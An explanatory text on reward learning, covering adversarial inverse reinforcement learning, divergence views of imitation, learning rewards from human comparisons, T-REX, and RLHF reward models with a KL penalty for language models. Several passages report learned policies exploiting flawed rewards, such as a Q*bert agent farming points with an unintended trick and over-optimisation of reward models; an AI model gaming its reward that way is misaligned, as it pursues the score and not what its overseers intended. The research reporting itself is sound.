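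Dai and colleagues replace the classifier with an unbounded cost and reward the generator for entropy. At the optimum, the entropy reward balances the cost, so the cost need not be flat and instead equals −ln p plus a constant, as in maximum-entropy IRL. They also show that adding an entropy reward to an ordinary GAN does not give both a correct generator and an informative discriminator, which suggests that the optional entropy term in GAIL would not make its reward informative either.

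### AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method that Fu and colleagues developed, applies the structured discriminator to single actions:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

The learner's reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − ln π(a|s), so the learner again maximises a learned reward plus entropy. If training succeeds, f equals the logarithm of the expert's policy, so the driver's turn towards A again gets −0.31. As before, this reward adds nothing to behavioural cloning and may fail as soon as the roads change.

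Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g and a shaping term built from a second network h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Suppose the driver earns 3 points at A, 2 at B and nothing elsewhere, with γ = 1. The values, including the entropy of her choices, are 3 at A, 2 at B, 0 at home and ln(e³ + e²) = 3.31 at the start S. If g is her true reward and h is the value, f is 0 + 3 − 3.31 = −0.31 for the turn towards A, as required, and 3 + 0 − 3 = 0 for leaving A. The shaping term accounts for the part of f that comes from planning ahead.

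The split does not guarantee the right answer, because other pairs of g and h fit the same drives. For example, g could be −1 at A, −2 at B and 0 at S, with h equal to −1 at A, −2 at B, −0.69 at S and 0 at home. The turn towards A still gets −0.31, and leaving A still gets 0. Suppose the council then opens a direct road home from S. Under the true reward she should still go through A, which earns her 3 points, but under the false one she should take the new road, because going through A loses her a point.

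Fu and colleagues prove that g is the true reward plus a constant if all of these conditions hold:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and g takes only the state as input.
- Each action has a certain outcome.
- Training finds the optimal f.
- Every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

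The driver's town does not meet the last condition. S leads to both A and B, so those two are linked, but no place leads both to home and to either A or B. If she could wait at junctions, A would lead both to itself and to home. How often she waited at A would then show how being at A compares with being at home, which we cannot tell from her drives.

The leftover constant is harmless if every trajectory has the same length, but if drives vary in length, adding a point per step would favour longer ones.

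They also prove the converse, that a reward which gives the right behaviour under all possible transitions must depend only on the state. Their counterexample swaps the destinations of two actions, like the diversion that swapped the roads to A and B.

### Testing the reward in a changed environment

To test transfer, Fu and colleagues learned a reward in one environment, froze it, and trained a new policy on it in another. They began with random problems of 16 states, only one of which had a reward. The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward, and the new policy trained on it was optimal after the transitions changed. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, the new policy was barely better than random.

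They then moved a wall in a maze, so that the learner had to go round the other side, and disabled and shrank two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better:

| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory discriminator, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
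| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, old policy reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. On the ant, the new policy got only 41 per cent of the score reached with the true reward, but it turned its body and crawled forward on its hind legs, while the alternatives did not move forward at all. In these experiments g was linear and h was a multi-layer network, so the simplicity of the reward may have helped it transfer.

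The trajectory-level method's failure is weak evidence about transfer, because the method also did badly without any change of environment. With 50 demonstrations of the normal ant, Fu and colleagues report that it scored 461, compared with 1,239 for AIRL, 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. AIRL and GAIL were about equally good at plain imitation, so learning a reward did not reduce performance much. Restricting the reward to states sometimes reduced it substantially. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,840 when the reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could not. A state-only reward cannot represent a preference about the actions themselves, such as saving effort.

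### What each divergence rewards

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, showed that these methods differ mainly in how they measure the gap between the expert's and the learner's visits to state-action pairs. AIRL minimises KL(learner‖expert), often called the reverse KL, and GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They added a variant called FAIRL for the forward KL, KL(expert‖learner). With a perfect classifier, the learner gets these rewards:

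| Method | Where the expert goes twice as often as the learner | Where the learner goes twice as often as the expert | Expected behaviour if the learner can't match the expert exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 0.69 | −0.69 | Does some of what the expert does and may omit the rest |
| GAIL, with reward ln D | −0.41 | −1.10 | Also tends to concentrate on part of it |
| FAIRL | −1.39 | 0.35 | Covers all of it, and possibly the gaps between |

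FAIRL's rewards seem backwards because they encourage the learner to go where it already goes more often than the expert does. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret this as making the learner first spread out and then move inwards to what the expert does most. The average of these rewards equals minus the forward KL divergence, but that alone does not prove that optimising the rewards step by step reduces the divergence.

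Minimising the forward KL sent the car towards the parked lorry. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that researchers often prefer the reverse KL because such behaviour can be dangerous. The reverse KL produces less varied behaviour, however, which would matter if the aim were to predict traffic on both sides of the lorry.

Maximum-entropy IRL fits the cost by maximum likelihood, which minimises the forward KL from the expert to the cost model. It then trains the policy, which minimises the reverse KL from the policy to that model. Finn and colleagues argue that using both directions is useful when the cost network is more flexible than the policy. For example, the cost can represent both ways round the lorry while the policy settles on one.

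Behavioural cloning also minimises a forward KL, but it compares only actions, in states that the expert visited, while the adversarial methods also compare the states. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested cloning, AIRL and FAIRL on four simulated walking and running tasks to find out whether the direction of the KL or the comparison of states matters. On the ant task, with four demonstrations, cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. Since FAIRL uses the forward KL and still did far better than cloning, they concluded that the adversarial methods' advantage comes from matching the states.

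That conclusion is convincing for these tasks, but the size of the gap is less certain. Each result comes from three training runs, and on one task cloning scored 1,804 with four demonstrations but 726 with 32, even though it should improve with more data. The experiment also doesn't show which direction of KL is better. As Ghasemipour and colleagues say, testing that would require experts who do a task in several distinct ways.

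*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) adds DAgger to the same scheme. DAgger corresponds to the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It does not need a classifier because it can consult the expert.

### Unstable training and irrelevant cues

In all the adversarial methods, the reward changes whenever the learner does. Fu and colleagues found that this can undo earlier training of the reward. If the learner stops making some mistake, its new samples no longer contain that mistake, and later updates can raise the reward for it again. The finished reward then works near the final policy but is hard to optimise from scratch, which may also partly explain why guided cost learning's finished cost did badly at pouring. Fu and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the classifier on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

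Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, list instability and an implicit bias in the reward among the practical difficulties. One source of bias is the sign of the reward. Ho and Ermon's cost is always negative, so the reward is positive at every step and the learner can gain by prolonging the episode. A reward of ln D is always negative, which favours ending the episode quickly. AIRL's reward can take either sign.

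AIRL requires the expert's policy to be stochastic, according to *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a page in the documentation for the imitation software library. If the expert never takes a particular action, the logarithm of that action's probability is minus infinity, so the classifier has no finite value to converge to.

A classifier can also separate expert from learner by cues that have nothing to do with the task, so a low classification error is not evidence of a good reward. Suppose the driver's recordings all come from June, while the learner practises in November. The bare trees are enough to identify the learner. It cannot change them, so D stays close to zero whichever way it turns, and the small differences between good and bad turns are lost. More demonstrations from June would not help. The designer has to remove the cue from the classifier's inputs or record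 the expert and learner under the same conditions.

Some researchers avoid training two networks against each other. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* derives a non-adversarial formulation for the reverse KL. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show that IRL is equivalent to fitting a policy by maximum likelihood, which removes the inner reinforcement learning, but the resulting reward has the same weakness as AIRL's f when it isn't split into reward and shaping terms. Han and colleagues' 2026 robot still learns by acting, but it uses a learned model to compare plans without physically trying each one.

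### Choosing between imitation and reward learning

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) classes GAIL as imitation learning, which produces no reward, and AIRL as inverse reinforcement learning, which does. Imitation is enough if you need only the expert's behaviour in the environment where you recorded it. Behavioural cloning is the first method to try if you have plenty of demonstrations, since it requires no practice in the environment. GAIL is a better fit if demonstrations are scarce and practice is easy. If the reward has to train new policies later, you should recover it with a method like AIRL, and make it depend only on states if they contain everything that matters. Before relying on that reward, you should test it by freezing it and training a new policy from scratch in a changed environment.

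## Learning a reward from comparisons

All the methods so far need someone who can do the task well. Nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but most people would recognise a backflip if they saw one. A person can instead judge which of two attempts is better, and the learner can infer the reward from these judgements, using the same model of noisy choice that maximum-entropy IRL applies to demonstrations.

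### Feedback as a choice from a set

Whatever kind of feedback a person gives, they could have given something else. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this to put demonstrations, comparisons and several other signals into one formula. The person picks an option c from a choice set with probability

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),  summed over all options c′ in the choice set

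This is the Boltzmann-rational model again. Like α in Bayesian IRL, β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Choice is random at β = 0 and approaches perfect as β grows. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by supposing that people settle for an option that is good enough. Among all probability distributions over the options that fall short of the best option by a given average amount, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy. The same argument was used for the model in maximum-entropy IRL.

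Rewards apply to trajectories, so the learner also needs a rule that says which trajectory each option stands for:

| Feedback | Options the person had | Trajectory an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | Itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | Itself |
| Pushing a robot's arm | Every possible push | The robot's planned motion, bent smoothly to follow the push |
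| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Standing still from then on, or finishing the plan |
| Reward or punishment | Plus or minus one | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
| An instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | An even mixture of the trajectories that fit the words |

The formula lets the learner treat a press of the robot's off switch as evidence about the reward. The person could have left the robot alone, so the learner can infer that standing still was probably better than whatever the robot was about to do.

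The observer knows both options in a comparison, but has to guess what the options were in a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse reward. For example, a driver may not have heard that a bypass has opened. If the observer includes the bypass among her options, every drive on the old road looks like evidence that she dislikes the bypass.

### Two terms instead of a partition function

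When the choice set contains every trajectory, the sum in the formula is the partition function Z, which guided cost learning estimated from robot motions. When it contains two trajectories, the sum has two terms. With β set to 1,

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp r(τ₁) / [exp r(τ₁) + exp r(τ₂)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)]))

Here r(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, just as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

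The cost fitted to the driver's three routes was 1.06 per mile. The model predicts that if she compared the routes on a map, she would prefer the 1-mile route to the 2-mile one 74 per cent of the time and to the 3-mile one 89 per cent. This assumes that she judges routes as consistently as she chooses them when driving. If she judged them twice as consistently, the 74 per cent would rise to 89. Jeon and colleagues therefore allow a separate β for each kind of feedback.

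To fit a reward, the learner minimises the sum of −ln P over the answers people gave. Suppose the driver compares the 1-mile and 2-mile routes ten times and picks the shorter one seven times. The sum is smallest when the cost per mile is ln(7/3) = 0.85, which gives the shorter route a 70 per cent chance of being picked. The calculation uses only the lengths of the two routes and the driver's choices, so it needs no map, list of other routes or sampler.

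When the reward function is a neural network, each gradient step raises the reward of the preferred trajectory and lowers that of the other. The size of the step is proportional to the probability the model gave to the opposite answer. If the model predicts a 74 per cent chance that the person prefers the shorter route, an answer for that route gets a weight of 0.26 and an answer against it gets 0.74. When the person's answers occur at the predicted rates, the steps in the two directions cancel on average.

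Fitting the reward is now a classification problem, though the learner still needs reinforcement learning to turn the reward into behaviour. It also needs pairs worth comparing.

### One demonstration against one sample

A short piece of algebra connects this loss to guided cost learning. Take one demonstration d and one robot motion s. Put both in the background batch, as Finn and colleagues did when their batches were small, and suppose the background distribution gives both the same density q. The loss, which is the cost of the demonstration plus the estimate of ln Z, becomes

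c(d) + ln { [exp(−c(d)) + exp(−c(s))] / 2q } = −ln { exp(−c(d)) / [exp(−c(d)) + exp(−c(s))] } − ln 2q

Since cost is negative reward, the first term on the right is the Bradley–Terry loss for a person who preferred d to s. The last term does not depend on the cost, so it has no effect on training. With one demonstration and one sample, guided cost learning therefore learns from a comparison. If the two densities differ, each cost gains a ln q term, like the one in the discriminator that Finn and colleagues later used to connect IRL with GANs.

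Guided cost learning and learning from comparisons share this loss, but they choose the preferred motion differently. Guided cost learning assumes that the demonstration is better than the robot's motion, without anyone comparing the two. That is safe while the robot is clumsy, but if the robot produces a better motion than the teacher's, the learner still raises that motion's cost. When a person compares two motions, either can be preferred, and both can come from the robot. The learner can then improve past anything the person could have demonstrated.

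With more samples in the batch, the loss describes a choice of d from a larger set, and as the set grows, the loss approaches that of maximum-entropy IRL. People can also judge more than two options at a time. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best of all the options, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For the driver's routes, the probability that she ranks them from shortest to longest is 0.68 × 0.74 ≈ 0.51.

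Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bring RLHF and maximum-entropy IRL into one framework. They prove that when the true reward is linear, a learner's estimate converges on it whether the learner fits whole rankings or splits them into pairs, though fitting whole rankings is more efficient with enough data. They also show that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can still fail, and that a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the reward gives better policies if the comparisons cover enough of the relevant behaviour.

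### From whole runs to short clips

Two groups had built systems of this kind by 2012. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by swarm robotics, where the goal is set for the whole swarm and nobody knows what reward or movements it implies for a single robot. The learner performs a run, an expert says whether it beats the best run so far, and the learner adjusts a linear score and tries again. The score's features are the fractions of time a run spends in different groups of sensor readings and motor commands, which the learner forms itself. On two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and scheduling a simulated cancer treatment, a couple of dozen comparisons were enough to learn a competent policy.

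Watching complete runs takes a lot of an expert's time. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli instead asked the expert to compare pairs of short runs that start from the same state. They inferred the expert's target policy rather than a reward, assuming that the expert prefers whichever run is closer to what that policy would have done. The learner keeps a probability distribution over target policies. To find a useful question, it can draw two policies from this distribution and look for a starting state from which they behave differently. In all four test problems, a program with a hand-designed target policy stood in for the expert, so the experiments did not show how well the method works with human answers.

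Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to neural networks and real people. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning updates it to raise the predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour and shows them to a person.
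3. Supervised learning fits the reward network to all the answers so far.

Each clip lasts 1 to 2 seconds. The person can choose either clip, call them equal or say the two can't be compared. The system discards the incomparable pairs and treats a tie as half a vote for each clip. The reward network scores every step, and the Bradley–Terry loss compares the two clips' total scores.

Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, but needed less than ten times as much human time. They chose the shortest clips that people could judge without spending most of the time working out what was going on. Longer clips each gave more information, but less per frame.

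Their clips generally start from different states, so one may look better only because it began in a better position. The written instructions for the Atari games told contractors to ignore how the player had got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip. If people follow this instruction, their answers are evidence about the rewards of individual steps, which comparisons of complete journeys don't determine. Otherwise, the network may learn to reward being in a good position.

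All the clips for a task have the same length, so adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change any prediction. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to an average of zero and scaled them to a fixed spread. They also stopped episodes from ending early when a robot fell or a player died, because an early ending gives away information about the task. Removing early endings also makes the arbitrary constant harmless, since no policy can gain by prolonging or shortening an episode.

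### Guarding against errors in the answers

People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, such a slip is almost impossible. If one clip is 10 points better, the other has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, and a single wrong answer adds 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random. The predicted probability becomes 0.9P + 0.05, where P is the Bradley–Terry probability. It never falls below 5 per cent, so the same slip adds only about 3 to the loss.

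They also trained an ensemble of reward networks, usually three, each on a different random resample of the answers. They normalised each network's rewards and trained the policy on the average. For each network, they held back about 37 per cent of its data to check for overfitting and adjusted its penalty on large weights accordingly.

The system also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show the person. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions differed most. This difference was a crude measure of how informative an answer would be, and in some tasks selecting pairs this way did worse than choosing them at random. Predictions can differ because a pair is confusing, in which case a person may not be able to judge it either.

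Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. To test the effect of this choice, they also trained networks on the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than these exact scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

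### Simulated robots and Atari games

The first tests used tasks with a known reward that was hidden from the learner. Contractors read a short description of each task and took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer a question. In other runs, a program answered according to the true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the policy close to one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from the program, the policy did slightly better than one trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success. On most tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. They were more useful on the task with a four-legged "ant", apparently because contractors had instructions to prefer a robot that stood upright.

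Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 3,300 answers from the program, the policy matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but it never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. With 5,500 human answers, it usually did about as well as with the same number from the program, or slightly worse. It failed to pass the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. On the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the policy beat the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the true score.

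These human results come from one training run per task, while the other curves average three or five runs. On two of the robot tasks, a researcher answered the questions instead of a contractor. The figures support the claim that a few hours of human answers can be enough, but small differences between the results from human and simulated answers mean little.

The experiments closest to the method's purpose involved behaviours that had no existing reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, a policy learned to keep level with other cars after about 1,300. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, and the evidence of success is a set of videos because there was no true reward to measure.

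People judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25, so asking even fewer questions would have saved little. They also found that people had to keep answering questions while the policy trained, because a reward fitted only to early behaviour could fail badly later.

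The system draws heavily on IRL. Christiano co-authored Finn and colleagues' 2016 paper on IRL and GANs. The 2017 paper cites guided cost learning as an earlier example of scaling reward learning to deep networks, and both methods train the reward and the policy together. The paper also describes its method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a person and a robot play a game to maximise the person's reward. In this case, the person can act only by stating preferences.

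### What demonstrations and comparisons each reveal

A demonstration can rule out more rewards than a comparison. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room to a goal, where the unknown reward depends on the rug, dirt on the rug and the goal. A person who prefers a path round the rug to a path across it shows that crossing the rug is bad. If both paths end at the goal, the comparison gives no information about the goal. Demonstrating the path round the rug also implies that the person prefers it to every path that misses the goal and every path that clips the rug's edge, so the demonstration is evidence about the rug, the dirt and the goal.

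The answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a choice among a thousand equally plausible routes carries about ten. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimate that comparisons yield a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time.

When there are few options, a well-chosen comparison can be almost as informative as a demonstration. In the three-route example, the precision gained is 0.40 from one drive, 0.38 from one comparison of the shortest and longest routes, and 0.19 from one comparison of the shortest and middle routes. The driver can also make a comparison without having to drive.

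Jeon and colleagues also tested which kind of evidence to request at each stage. They used eight simulated grids of 25 × 25 squares, four for asking questions and four for testing, with a reward that depended on three colour values. At each of ten steps, the learner chose the question expected to eliminate the most candidate rewards. Demonstrations were best at first, when little was known, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Using both gave better results than demonstrations alone and took fewer questions than comparisons alone.

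This experiment simulated a person who never made a mistake, and it treated a demonstration as no more effort than a comparison. In practice, guiding a robot's arm through a task takes much longer than the few seconds needed for a comparison, and some demonstrations are impossible. Accounting for these difficulties would favour comparisons earlier on.

Comparisons can only cover behaviour that a person or an agent has already produced. If a game gives no points until the player fetches a distant key, and the agent never gets near it, none of the pairs will include reaching the key. A demonstration can show the agent how to get there.

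### Ranking imperfect demonstrations

IRL usually looks for a reward under which the demonstrator is nearly optimal, so a poor demonstrator leads to a poor policy. T-REX, introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), avoids this by fitting a reward that explains a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. If a player improved with each game, a reward fitted to that ranking may also give a higher score to a game better than any of those demonstrated.

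The ranking also rules out trivial solutions such as a reward of zero everywhere, which cannot explain why one demonstration was better than another.

For most of the Atari games, T-REX used 12 recorded playthroughs, which give only 66 pairs. Brown and colleagues cut the recordings into fragments of 50 to 100 observations and trained on 6,000 pairs of fragments. Each fragment took the rank of its playthrough, so some labels were wrong because a good playthrough can contain a bad stretch. Brown and colleagues also chose the pairs so that the fragment from the better playthrough never started earlier than the one from the worse playthrough. This encourages a reward that rises as the game proceeds, much as guided cost learning's penalty discouraged rising costs.

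The recordings came from reinforcement learning agents at different stages of training, and the true scores determined the ranking. T-REX did not see the scores or the agents' actions. The table compares the resulting policies with GAIL and with a form of behavioural cloning that also learns without seeing actions:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
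| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. Brown and colleagues report the best of three training runs, so a typical run would have scored lower. A high score also doesn't prove that the learned reward was right. In Q*bert, the reward predicted the true scores of new games poorly, but the policy happened to find a way to collect points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration contained. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games that neither side won clearly.

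Rankings from people were much less accurate. Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare videos of the same games and took the most common of six answers for each pair. Between 63 and 88 per cent of the labels agreed with the true scores, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. On a simulated hopping robot, its performance dropped little when up to about 15 per cent of the pairs were ranked wrongly. It also learned useful rewards on the robot tasks when the only ranking was the order of a learning agent's attempts, with later attempts assumed to be better.

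T-REX uses no human input after the initial ranking. This saves effort, but nobody corrects the reward when the policy starts to do things that were not in the demonstrations.

### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons on nine Atari games. Their agent first imitated recordings of an expert game tester. It then improved on the imitation using a reward learned from comparisons of 1.7-second clips, which people or a program continued to judge during training. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, and shorter ones had a half, a quarter or a sixth as many.

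With about 1,000 comparisons, the agent beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. It scored higher than the human expert in Pong and Enduro, which imitation alone could not achieve. The demonstrations helped most where exploration was hard. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress. In Q*bert, the agent did better with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. They hurt performance in Enduro because the expert played that game relatively poorly.

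In some experiments the system also created comparisons automatically. It paired clips of the agent's early play with clips from the demonstrations and marked the demonstration as the winner. This is the one-demonstration, one-sample comparison from the algebra above. Ibarz and colleagues relate it to GAIL. The automatic labels improved results in the three games with the hardest exploration. They made results worse in Breakout, where the human player never used the best strategy, tunnelling through the bricks and bouncing the ball around behind them, so the demonstration was not always the better clip.

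Most of these runs used simulated answers. When contractors answered instead, the results were similar in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Some of the contractors' mistakes were systematic. They tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting reward sometimes trapped the agent in pointless repetition. They also penalised the character for dying in Montezuma's Revenge, although dying doesn't lower the game's score.

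If nobody can provide demonstrations, an agent can find varied behaviour by itself. PEBBLE, a later method, first trains the policy to visit as wide a range of states as possible, so that people's first comparisons are informative. It also recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience whenever the reward network changes, so that the policy does not learn from outdated rewards.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared PEBBLE with an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE did better on most of them. The benchmark's simulated teachers had human failings. For example, some gave more weight to the end of a clip, and others gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from correct answers, including those of a teacher who declared ties or skipped pairs in which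 neither clip was good. On a difficult four-legged walking task, allowing ties and skipped questions worked better than requiring a choice between the clips every time. But both methods often performed poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers, even though the 10 per cent error rate was lower than the 12 to 37 per cent that Brown and colleagues found among their online workers.

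## The reward model in language-model training

Companies training chat assistants ask people to compare written answers instead of clips of robots. Most of Christiano and colleagues' method still applies, and text is in some ways an easier environment than a robot's.

### Writing as a decision problem

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. A trajectory is a prompt and its complete answer. In an example from Sun and van der Schaar, a model continues "The color of the sky" with "is", then "blue", and then stops.

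The transitions are known and involve no chance, since picking a token always adds it to the end of the text. A language model therefore doesn't need to practise to learn what its actions do, as the PR2 robot did. Text is difficult because there are so many possible answers. Llama 3, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁵¹¹ answers of 100 tokens. Dynamic programming made Z computable on a road map, but it doesn't help here. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that the states in text form a tree. Two different openings never lead to the same state, so there are no shared sums to reuse and nobody can compute Z exactly.

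Language-model training also has no built-in reward, like the score in an Atari game, that measures whether an answer is helpful. RLHF supplies one with a reward model, which usually scores only the finished answer. One can therefore also treat the whole answer as a single action.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. RLHF then begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on people's written answers to sample prompts. This is behavioural cloning, where the state is the text so far and the correct action is the next token the writer wrote.

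*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) lists several weaknesses of fine-tuning a language model on human demonstrations. The loss doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. The model has to give some probability to careless demonstrations as well as good ones. When generating text, the model also has to continue its own output, which may differ from the text it was trained on.

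The last of these is the problem of compounding errors, and it is unclear how much it matters for text. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, cite a recent proof that behavioural cloning does not get worse on longer tasks if the learner minimises the loss exactly, which a neural network cannot do. Practice, the usual remedy, may also help less than it does in driving, because a driver can return to her route after a wrong turn but a language model cannot delete a token unless its designers give it a way to backtrack.

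### Collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They started with 123,169 posts, each with a short summary by the person who posted it. Paid labellers then compared pairs of summaries, some written by people and some by models, and the researchers published 64,832 of these comparisons. In an earlier project, labellers had approved of summaries that the researchers thought poor. This time the researchers gave detailed instructions and regular feedback. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of a sample of pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73 per cent.

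The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. A new final layer that outputs a single number replaces the one that gave token probabilities. The network takes a post and a complete summary as input, and training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on the difference between the scores of two summaries of the same post. The loss depends only on this difference, so the researchers then shifted the scores to make the human-written summaries average zero.

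In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to a wide range of instructions. They used it to train InstructGPT from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, reward-model training 33,000, and reinforcement learning another 31,000 that needed no human answers or judgements.

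For each reward-model prompt, a labeller ranked 4 to 9 answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Training on all the pairs from one prompt together prevented the overfitting, and also meant the network had to process each answer only once.

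The language models had up to 175 billion parameters, but the reward model had only 6 billion, because training a larger one could be unstable. It correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by labellers whose data it had trained on, and 69.6 per cent of those made by other labellers. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would.

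### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The last step trains the language model to raise its score while staying close to the model it started from. For a prompt x and an answer y, the full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy in training, and π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the supervised model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is KL(π‖π_ref). The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β that Jeon and colleagues use for a person's reliability.

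An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the trainer can apply the penalty one token at a time. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the penalty for that token is 0.69β.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those in the reward model's training data, where its scores are most reliable. Without the penalty, over-optimisation begins sooner.

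Both projects used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the trainer subtracts the KL penalty.
3. A separate value network predicts the final score from the text so far. If an answer turns out better than predicted, the update makes its tokens more likely, and if it turns out worse, less likely.
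4. The update stops counting further gains once a token's probability has moved outside a narrow band around its old value, so the policy changes little in each round.

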